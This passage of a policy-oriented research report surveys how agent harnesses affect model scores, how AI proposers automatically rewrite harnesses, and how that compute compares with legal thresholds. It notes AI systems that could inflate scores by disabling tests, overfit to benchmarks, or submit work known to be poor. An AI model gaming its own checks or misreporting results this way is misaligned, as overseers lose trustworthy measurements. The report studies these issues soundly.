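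In the most extreme cases, a model in the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. By one estimate, algorithmic progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving would equal two years of that progress. The cost figures need some caution. For example, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page calculates costs without the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed, so an agent that resends a long history at every step would look more expensive than it is.

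On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, it improved some models and harmed others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order after the switch, close to the 50% expected from random ordering.

Gundlach and colleagues used a regression to compare the importance of models and scaffolds. The outcome was each agent's score on a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that going from 94% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. They first predicted this score from the logarithm of the price and a separate adjustment for each benchmark, which together explained about half of the variance (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model instead.

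They caution that most of the results depend on using HAL's general scaffold as the baseline, and that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. They also note that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their own benchmarks and so would do less well on others.

The regression also biases the comparison towards scaffolds. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their terms are fitted to that benchmark alone, while each model has a single term for all of them. Better models also tend to cost more, so the price variable absorbs some of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to the model. The finding is about value for money in this set of agents, and it doesn't mean that a good scaffold can make up for any weakness in the model.

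*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It used a statistical model to split each agent's ability on SWE-bench Verified into parts due to the AI model, the scaffold and their particular pairing. Across 166 public runs, models accounted for 53% of the variance, scaffolds for 38% and pairings for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the analysis could hardly separate the effects of model and scaffold. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Across 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

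Differences in the range of models compared explain much of the disagreement. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved so much over those three years that the choice of model was bound to matter more than the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues say that the harness often matters more than the model, but they limit this claim to long tasks and frontier models of similar strength. Both findings can be true, and both matter for a compute threshold. A scaffold is unlikely to make a model trained with a hundredth of the threshold compute as capable as the models above the threshold, but it could easily determine which of two models just either side of the threshold is more capable.

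### METR's null result

METR, a research organisation that measures how capable AI agents are, found that scaffolds made much less difference. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe has the model advise itself, generate several possible actions and rate them before carrying out the best. Critics had asked whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more effort into, would give longer horizons.

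In February 2026, METR reported a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the models' time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is effectively a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

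METR tested whether Claude Code needed a larger token budget. Opus had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, but raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. Staff also read transcripts of tasks where the products did badly, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. Some of the remaining failures reflected what the products are for. GPT-5 in Codex would end a run by offering further help when there was no user. Opus in Claude Code sometimes drew up a plan, found at the last step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

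METR's confidence intervals are wide, so this null result does not rule out a moderate difference. METR also thinks the specialised GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex than GPT-5 does, though it doubts the gain would more than double the time horizon.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex caused much of the change in what AI could do for software engineers during 2025. METR replied in the comments that it had tested both products. That does not fully answer the objection, because METR's agents work alone, while most users of Claude Code and Codex check and redirect the work as they go. A scaffold that makes this easier could be very valuable at work without increasing a model's measured time horizon.

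### Why the comparisons disagree

Weak baselines account for many of the largest gains. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results in which GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 12% of a small version of SWE-bench Verified in HAL's general scaffold and 46% in SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 34% to 68%. A scaffold that leaves GPT-5 at 12% on such tasks hinders the model. METR started from scaffolds that already worked, and its preliminary measurements suggested that it had used the better of the two for each model. Replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one seems to matter far more than making a decent one elaborate.

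Better models can also make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on *SWE-bench Verified* in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, according to Vals AI's leaderboard. Elaborate scaffolds once added 10 points or more on this benchmark, but they could now add at most about 3. They may still help on harder tasks, as Starace's results for Opus suggest.

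The effect of a scaffold also depends on the kind of task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two nearly identical prompts for an agent built on Codex. The revised prompt raised average scores in all four configurations tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark. On Terminal-Bench the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling. Developers have spent years refining coding agents on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, which may leave less for a general prompt to fix.

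Specialist scaffolds have an advantage on the benchmarks they were built for, whereas METR tested Claude Code and Codex on varied tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code is a general product and did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, one of HAL's benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from training Claude inside Claude Code. If so, the benefit did not show up in METR's test of Opus 4.5.

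Some scaffolds also get their results by using more inference compute. LATS is the clearest case, and several specialist scaffolds on HAL raised accuracy only by using many more tokens. The better prompt in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* cost more to run, and the paper could not determine whether it helped through better use of information, extra inference or both. Comparing such scaffolds at equal budgets leaves out part of what they offer, but comparing them with unlimited budgets attributes gains to them that a simple loop might have matched with more attempts.

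Finally, the same scaffold suits some models better than others. In *AgentSynth* (2025), adding a scaffold for planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of the weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on the easiest computer-use tasks. But Haiku, also a weaker model, got about half as many of the easier GAIA questions right with the planner-then-executor scaffold as with either of the others. An earlier study, *Agent psychometrics* (2026), treated an agent's ability as the model's plus the scaffold's. Bulut tested this and rejected a strict sum, although the departure is usually small. In one exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the company EPAM, while GPT-4o scored 26% with that scaffold and 38 to 39% with two others.

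Averages can hide such effects even with recent models. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of 16 engineering design tasks, compared GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and in mini-SWE-agent. The model produced valid designs for 14 tasks in one scaffold and 13 in the other, but its score was lower with mini-SWE-agent on 11 tasks and higher on four. Sonnet 5.5 produced 11 valid designs in Claude Code and 12 in mini-SWE-agent, again with large differences on individual tasks. Each combination had only one run per task, so some of these differences are due to chance. Still, if a law is concerned with one dangerous ability, equal averages across two scaffolds are weak evidence that the choice of scaffold doesn't affect that ability.

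The studies suggest that replacing a sound general scaffold with a polished one adds between 0 and about 10 points for a recent model working alone. Repairing a poor scaffold can add 30 points or more. These comparisons mostly involve scaffolds that people designed, and an AI agent that rewrites its own scaffold might find larger gains.

### From benchmark points to training compute

A gain of 10 points has no fixed value in training compute, because it depends on how fast scores rise with compute on that benchmark. Suppose that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as in the HotpotQA estimate:

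| Points added by ten times the compute | Value of a 10-point scaffold gain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100 times the compute |
| 15 | 4.6 times |
| 30 | 2.2 times |

For a model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold compute, the same 10 points would be far more than enough to close the gap in the first case but well short in the other two. Where extra training barely raises the score, the compute-equivalent gain is very large even if the scaffold adds little to the score. Real scores also flatten near 0% and 100%, so the value of a point depends on the model's current score.

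The gain can also vary with model size. Davidson and colleagues point out that this makes their definition ambiguous. They define the gain as how much more compute an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one, but it could equally be defined as how much less compute an enhanced model could use and still match the unenhanced model's original score. The two measures differ if larger models benefit more from a scaffold. The second seems more relevant to a threshold because it measures how far below 10²⁵ FLOP a developer could stay and still match an unenhanced model trained with that much compute.

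Converting a scaffold's gain into an equivalent increase in training compute would require a family of models trained in the same way at three or more sizes, with known training compute. Models from different developers would not be suitable, and Mertens and colleagues found that training efficiency varies widely even within one company. Researchers would have to run each model several times in both the old and the new scaffold, fix or report the inference compute, and use tasks chosen in advance that the scaffold's designers had not worked with. They could then fit a curve of performance against training compute for each scaffold and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. *Corral*, the test framework in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), already runs each model in each scaffold on a fixed set of science tasks, but measuring a compute-equivalent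 gain would require using that design with models of known training compute. Leading developers rarely publish that figure, so the work might have to start with smaller open models, whose gains may not carry over to frontier models.

For some scaffolds the conversion may have no answer, even when the model can attempt the task alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a student model could learn to do without the scaffold its teacher used. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did. Larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason, based on a standard but unproven assumption about computational complexity. A model that writes only a short chain of thought can do a limited amount of computation per answer, and a scaffold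 that carries out a long search can exceed that limit. More training would not remove the limit, so C′ would not exist unless the unaided model could also write a longer chain of thought.

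## How an AI agent improves its own harness, and how much compute that takes

People wrote most of the harnesses compared so far. An engineer reads the records of failed runs, works out what went wrong, changes the code and tries again. In automated harness optimization, also called harness evolution, an AI agent does this work. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) says this probably became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. The paper's agent can get through dozens of harness versions in a few hours.

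### The optimization loop

The loop has two roles. The solver is the model that attempts the tasks, and the proposer is the model that reads the results and edits the harness. One model can play both roles. The solver's weights stay fixed throughout. Most versions of the loop follow these steps:

1. Run the solver in the current harness on a set of tasks, the search set.
2. Save the score for each task along with a trace, which records what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.
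3. Give the proposer the harness code, the scores and the traces, and let it edit the code.
4. Check that the new harness runs and, in most versions, score it.
5. Keep or reject the edit according to a fixed rule.
6. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
7. Measure the final harness on a held-out set of tasks that played no part in the search.

Lee and colleagues write the goal as finding the harness H* with the highest expected score:

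- H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the trace that the fixed model produces when it attempts x in harness H, and r is the score. Training uses calculus to find which small change to each weight will reduce the error. No equivalent method exists for code, so the proposer has to infer from the traces why a run failed and what might have prevented it.

### Three versions of the loop

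In Meta-Harness, the proposer, which writes new harnesses, is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Each harness is a single Python file, and the proposer may rewrite any part of it. The system saves the code, scores and traces of every version in a folder that the proposer can search. In the most demanding setting, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. Every harness that runs remains a candidate, and the researchers choose from the best ones at the end.

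In a text classification test, the median harness scored 50.0% on the search set when the proposer could read the traces, but 34.6% when it had only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Meta-Harness started from two human-written harnesses. The better one, Terminus-KIRA, scored 74.7% with Opus 4.6 and 33.7% with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The search raised these scores to 76.4% and 37.6%. Early in the run, the proposer tried two candidates that each combined a code repair with a rewritten prompt, and both lowered performance. It identified the rewritten prompt as the likely cause and tested the repairs separately. The best candidate of the run was a safer change it tried later, which only added to the existing harness.

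*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer more structure. GPT-5.4 solves the tasks, analyses the traces and edits the harness. The harness keeps seven kinds of component in separate files, including the system prompt, the tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that intervenes between the model and its tools). For every edit, the proposer must predict which tasks the edit will fix and which it might break. The next round tests those predictions, and the system reverts edits that didn't work. The proposer cannot write to the scoring code or the model settings, so it cannot raise its score by disabling a test or switching to a stronger model.

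The harness started with a single tool, for running commands. Ten rounds of revision took about 32 hours and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% with the same model. Lin and colleagues then put the new components into the original harness one kind at a time. The memory added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3 and the middleware 2.2, all changes that a search limited to editing the prompt could not have made. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points.

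Both teams searched for better harnesses and measured their final scores on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, so these gains may not carry over to new tasks. When Lin and colleagues moved their harness to SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original, but used 12% fewer tokens. Meta-Harness has better evidence from text classification, where its harness scored 48.6% on unseen examples, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one.

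The strictest rule for accepting edits comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*. The same model is solver and proposer, and it may change only certain settings in one file, such as instructions, tools and limits on tool use. The system groups failures by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. It then tests each edit on two sets of tasks. If ΔA and ΔB are the changes in the number of tasks passed on each set, the system accepts the edit only when:

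- ΔA ≥ 0, ΔB ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

The proposer sees traces from set A only. The Self-Harness paper calls set B "held-out", but scores on B help determine which edits are kept, so it is not a fully independent test. The final harnesses did better on set B for all three models on all three benchmarks. The open-weight model GLM-5 had both the smallest gain, 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the largest, 36.7 points on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks involve several simulated apps. Most of the edits that were kept were short. Those for the model MiniMax M2.5 included an instruction to create the required output file early and another to change its approach after 50 tool calls.

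### What "self-improving" means when the weights stay fixed

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code once it has proved the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses tests instead of proofs. It keeps a collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and it is more likely to build new versions from those that score better. SICA, another coding agent from 2025, also edits its own code and selects versions by score.

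Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, compares such systems by who edits what. This table is adapted from that comparison:

| System | Same model solves and proposes? | Proposer runs in the harness it edits? | What it may edit | Which edits survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | Yes | All code | Higher scores make a version likelier to be built on |
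| SICA | Yes | Yes | All code | Those that score best |
| Meta-Harness | Usually not | No | All code | Those that score best |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Yes | No | Seven kinds of component | Those whose predicted effects appear |
| Self-Harness | Yes | Yes, though a separate program applies the edits | Certain settings | Those that help on one task set and harm neither |
| Xu | Yes | Yes | All code | Any that leave the harness working |

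In all six systems, the model itself does not change, so it performs as before if someone puts it back in the original harness. The improvement is in the surrounding software, which people can copy, inspect or delete, and sometimes use with another model. People still choose the tasks, the scoring method and the number of rounds.

"Self" also covers several arrangements. When Opus 4.6 edits a harness for a weaker model, it is improving another model's harness rather than its own. In Agentic Harness Engineering, one model has every role, but the proposer works in a separate harness that doesn't change, so a better solver does not lead to a better proposer. One improvement can help produce the next only if the proposer runs in the harness it is editing, and even then improvement may not speed up. Xu built such a system but did not compare it with a proposer in a fixed harness, so it is unclear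 whether the model became any better at editing.

### One model rewrites a 49-line harness

Xu ran the loop separately with GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, both from the Chinese company Z.ai, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model started from the same 49 lines of Python, called the seed. The seed contained a system prompt of a few sentences, one tool for running commands, and a loop that stopped when the model replied without using the tool. It set no limit on how long a command could run or how much text a command could return.

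In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro, GAIA2 (a simulated phone on which new messages arrive while the agent works), OfficeQA Pro (questions about old US Treasury bulletins) and τ³-Bench banking (conversations with bank customers). The same model then started a fresh session in the same harness, received complete records of all 60 attempts, and edited the harness's code. It also kept notes for its later sessions.

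The model could change any part of the harness but could add at most 500 lines in the first round, a limit that fell to 100 in the fifth. Xu set this limit because harnesses in earlier trials had filled up with rules that suited only individual tasks. A new version had to stay within the limit, change nothing outside the harness and complete a trial run. There was no check on whether it scored better than the version it replaced.

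These are the average percentages of held-out tasks that each model completed, with 95% confidence intervals for the change. The commercial harness is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

| Model | Seed | After five rounds | Commercial harness | Change from seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
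| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The result for Sol is the most reliable, because Xu ran the whole process three times and got averages between 60.2 and 61.0. In less than a day, GLM-5.3 and Sol each built a harness that roughly matched the commercial ones built by large companies' engineers, but neither clearly surpassed them. A difference of about four points in either direction could have gone undetected.

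Much of the improvement came from repairing the seed's obvious faults. With the seed, 4 to 7% of attempts crashed, often because a command returned more text than the model could accept. All four models limited the length of command output in the first round. For Sol, nearly all of the gain came from tasks on which the seed had crashed or run out of time. But for GLM-5.3, more than half came from tasks that the seed had finished with a wrong answer.

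Some of the new features resembled good working habits. In its third round, Sol added an independent review, which clears the conversation and has the model check its work using only the task and the files. On one OfficeQA question, Sol reached the same wrong figure, 42,587 million euros, in the seed and in its new harness. During the review, it found that a later bulletin had revised the data, and it corrected the answer to 44,174 million.

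Xu also tested Sol on five benchmarks not used in the search. Its average rose from 58.5 to 70.9, close to its 71.2 in Codex. But nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with about 100,000 stored web pages, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The seed had crashed on 65 of the 100 tasks because searches returned too much text. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

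Luna's result shows that an agent can make itself worse when nobody checks whether its edits help. In the first round, Luna added code to delete old messages when a conversation became too long. This sometimes deleted information it still needed, so its runs got longer. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repeated steps, and over the next three rounds it reduced the text it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In 89 of 100 held-out runs on GAIA2, Luna deleted the user's request after reading it. The share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 6% to 31%.

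Stronger models can make such mistakes too. Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash continued for two more rounds on Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes images and video, and improved by 10 and 17 points on those tasks. In the last round, Sol added a rule that ended a task as soon as it sent the user a message. Sol had previously solved 8 of 20 GAIA2 tasks in which the situation changes after the first message, but solved none with the new rule.

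### Which models are best at improving harnesses

Xu's weaker models gained less, but the design cannot separate their skill at editing from their skill at the tasks. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, kept the solver the same and varied the proposer. Five models each tried to improve a harness for a weaker model, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash or GPT-5.4 mini, on four benchmarks. The proposer could run a limited number of tests before submitting one harness, which the researchers scored on hidden tasks. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the proposer achieved:

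- normalized gain = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

Claude Opus 5 ranked first of the five models, and GPT-5.6 Terra ranked last. Three runs per combination were too few to rank Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against one another. The newest Claude and GPT models tested, from July 2026, were better proposers than those from November 2025 in all six comparisons.

This matters for compute thresholds because the proposer and the solver can be different models. A company can use a frontier model to improve the harness of a small open-weight model, which then doesn't need the editing skill that Luna lacked. The small model may become more useful each time a better proposer comes out, while its own training compute stays the same.

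How much the proposer can add depends heavily on the starting harness. On GAIA, the average normalized gain was 0.31 from a harness that did not work at all and 0.16, or about 9 percentage points, from one that already scored 47.5%. From a harness that scored 59.6%, the average gain was only 1 point. The pattern was the same on Terminal-Bench, where a harness that scored 38% gained about 1 point on average. These averages include weak proposers as well as Opus 5, but they fit Xu's finding that the search mostly catches up with existing good harnesses. On three of the four benchmarks, the improved harnesses kept only part of their gains when Ursekar and colleagues tried them with other solvers.

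Reading the traces was less useful here than in the Meta-Harness test. Proposers requested full traces in only 7 of 180 runs, and those that spent more of their actions reading results tended to gain less. That is only a correlation. Proposers also received a result for each task, which may have been enough to find the faults. Proposers that edited more parts of the harness generally gained more.

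Some of the edits used extra inference compute. In one OfficeQA run, Opus 5 made the solver research each question several times in parallel and combine the answers. It tried between three and six attempts per question. A harness like this uses more compute on every later task, whereas the search for it uses compute only once.

### What one search costs in compute

Xu reports enough detail to estimate the compute for GLM-5.3. The model's 300 attempts at the training tasks used 447.4 million input tokens and 10.8 million output tokens, or about 1.5 million tokens per attempt. The five editing sessions used another 23.5 million. The total is about 482 million tokens, which cost $290 at list prices, including $12 for editing.

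The other number needed is the count of active parameters. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the family, gives 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* found no official figure for the newer models, though they belong to the same line. LM Studio's *GLM-5.3*, a page from a company that offers the model, also gives 40 billion. The approximation for inference then gives:

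- 2 × 40 billion × 482 million ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is probably too high. For 78% of the input in the task attempts, the provider reused stored results from earlier requests instead of processing the text again. Leaving out those tokens reduces the estimate to about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute that the formula leaves out would add some of this back. Neither correction matters much next to the legal limits:

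| Legal limit | FLOP | Size relative to the search |
|---|---|---|
| EU limit for modifying a model without systemic risk, if its training compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 860 times |
| EU limit for modifying a model with systemic risk, if its training compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 86,000 times |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 260,000 times |
| Threshold in California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 2.6 million times |

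Someone would have to repeat the search 86,000 times, at a cost of about $25 million, to use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The search used about a fifteenth of the compute in the earlier example of fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens.

Even a larger search would use little compute. Agentic Harness Engineering made two attempts at each of 89 tasks in each of ten rounds, or 1,780 attempts. Its harnesses used roughly half a million tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, the 1,780 task attempts would have used about 0.9 billion tokens. The size of GPT-5.4 is not public, but even with a trillion active parameters, they would have taken 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 2,000 times less than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

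The dollar cost varies more than the token count. Xu's three runs with Sol used similar numbers of tokens but cost $203, $624 and $650. In the two expensive runs, the new harness changed earlier parts of the conversation before every request, so the provider could reuse much less of its previous computation. GLM-5.3-Flash completed the five rounds for $23.

The loop never changes the model's weights, so all of this compute is inference and normally adds nothing to the model's training compute total. A threshold low enough to cover the search would also cover ordinary use, since a customer who gave GLM-5.3 another 300 tasks of the same kind would use about as much compute.

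### When the traces become training data

The legal position changes if a developer trains the model on what happened during the search. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, built a system that can do both. After each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether to edit the harness or train the solver, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The training uses LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On all three tasks in the study, Sonnet edited the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training:

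| Task | Start | After harness edits | After training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the criminal charge in Chinese legal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for an AI chip (score, higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from genetic data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Harness edits produced most of the gain on the genetic data but hardly any on the chip code, where training made the program about 12 times faster than the best result from harness edits alone. The study did not include training without the harness edits. On the legal cases, the training also used scores from the test set, so 70.1% is not a held-out result.

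The training itself counts as training compute, although Hebbar and colleagues do not report how much they used. For a developer training its own model, the EU's rule on synthetic data would add the compute used to generate the traces. The total could still be small. Training GLM-5.3 once on all 482 million tokens from Xu's search would take 6 × 40 billion × 482 million, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Adding the search brings the total to 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 65,000 times less than the EU threshold. This overestimates the compute needed, because each request repeats much of the one before and a developer would not need to train on the same text twice.

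Training on traces also puts the gain into the weights, so the model keeps it when moved to a different harness. Further training can produce large gains. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, with no change to the base model. Scores rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai's training included reinforcement learning on long tasks, so the compute it used adds to the training total, unlike compute used for a harness search.

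## How much of the reported gain survives controlled tests

A harness search gives a model many attempts at the same tasks, and some succeed by luck. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that can make these lucky successes look like improvements in the harness.

Earlier studies did not test whether simpler uses of the same inference compute would do as well. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. A search that runs every task five times gets the same benefit, regardless of how it changes the harness.

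The studies also reported final scores on the same tasks they had used for the search, as in the Terminal-Bench results for Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering. A harness can therefore raise its score by storing facts about those tasks.

### Equal budgets on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Every method started from a harness with a single command tool and had a budget of five attempts per task:

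- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and chooses one.
- Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its last attempt before the next.
- Harness evolution edits one shared harness between rounds, using Lin and colleagues' Agentic Harness Engineering.
- Harness scaling edits the harness separately for each task.

In one version of the test, the model had to judge its own attempts. In the other, each method could see whether an attempt had passed the benchmark's tests. These are the average scores for the three models:

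| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Without test results, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7. With test results, harness evolution gained 2 points and parallel sampling gained 14. This second comparison favors parallel sampling, which gets credit for a task if any of its five attempts passes, while harness evolution's 69.7 here is a success rate per attempt. When both get credit for any pass in five attempts, harness evolution scores 79.0, 3 points behind parallel sampling.

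Wang and colleagues tested whether the evolved harness helped on new tasks. They searched on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select a harness and kept 34 for the final test. The average score was 63.2 before and after. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 and GPT-5.4 stayed the same. Each of the 34 tasks is worth about 3 points, so the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points, but the results make a large gain unlikely.

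Wang and colleagues also switched off a component that looks up harnesses other people have built for the benchmark, and ran a smaller search than Lin and colleagues, who had run ten rounds with two attempts per task. But when Wang and colleagues doubled the budget for Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 0.3 points below the starting one on the held-out tasks.

The edits were mostly sensible. Many recorded a fact about one task, such as which version of a program to install, that a competent agent could have found out during the attempt. They saved time on tasks the model could already solve but rarely helped with the hardest ones.

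Proposers are also poor judges of their own edits. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) examined 150 harness versions from real searches and classed 45 to 48% of the edits as harmful. Of the errors outside the prompt, 94% remained in the final harness. When asked whether an edit would help or hurt, the three models tested averaged 33 to 55% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

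### Larger gains in unfamiliar games

Terminal-Bench may be a poor place to look for gains, because a command tool and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing. Each level is scored by dividing the human number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

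One experiment compared sequential refinement with harness scaling, in which the agent could write its own notes, instructions and tools while playing. Both used the same well-developed harness, but with memory switched off for refinement. Across 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with refinement and 77.5 with harness scaling, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2, an improvement of about 80% for each. When the agent could write only notes, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9, so tools and instructions account for much of the gain.

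One game required the agent to compare small symbols, which GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write a program to compare the symbols pixel by pixel, it finished all six in 256 actions.

The budget in this test was 2,000 game actions. Thinking and running self-written tools did not count toward this limit, so the two methods may have used quite different amounts of inference compute. On five games from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks with detailed feedback, both methods had a 12-hour limit instead, and harness scaling started from Claude Code or Codex. The advantage shrank to 13% for Opus 4.8 and 9% for GPT-5.4.

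The agent built each of these harnesses for one game, and nobody tested whether they help with another. The harnesses show that an agent can adapt its software to an unfamiliar problem while working on it, if it gets frequent feedback.

### Splitting a gain into its sources

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, set out to measure how much of a gain comes from each source. They start with the original harness, H₀, and the evolved one, Ĥ, and build a variant of each. The scaled H₀ gets as much inference compute per task as Ĥ uses, for example through extra attempts. The neutral Ĥ is the evolved harness with any shortcuts specific to the benchmark disabled. An AI agent proposes both variants and a person reviews them. If S is the score on the search set, then:

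- test-time scaling: T = S(scaled H₀) − S(H₀)
- overfitting: O = S(Ĥ) − S(neutral Ĥ)
- remainder: G = S(neutral Ĥ) − S(scaled H₀)

The three add up to the whole gain, S(Ĥ) − S(H₀).

In one case, Meta-Harness improved a harness for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The evolved harness called the model 1.44 times as often, so Ding and colleagues gave the original harness three attempts per task instead of two. That alone solved 3 more tasks. The evolved harness also warned the model whenever a patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful patches in the search set had been short. Disabling this warning lost 3 tasks. The split is therefore:

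| Source | Tasks | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time scaling | 3 | 23% |
| Overfitting | 3 | 23% |
| Remainder | 7 | 54% |

The remainder includes at least one useful repair. The new harness shows an error when a command has failed to change a file, so that the model doesn't submit a patch without the intended edit.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and found statistically significant gains in 21. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and test-time scaling 14%, leaving 32% that neither explained. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the four benchmarks, ALFWorld and LiveMath, accounted for 13 of the 21 cases, and overfitting explained about 85% of the gain in those cases, compared with about 3% in the other eight.

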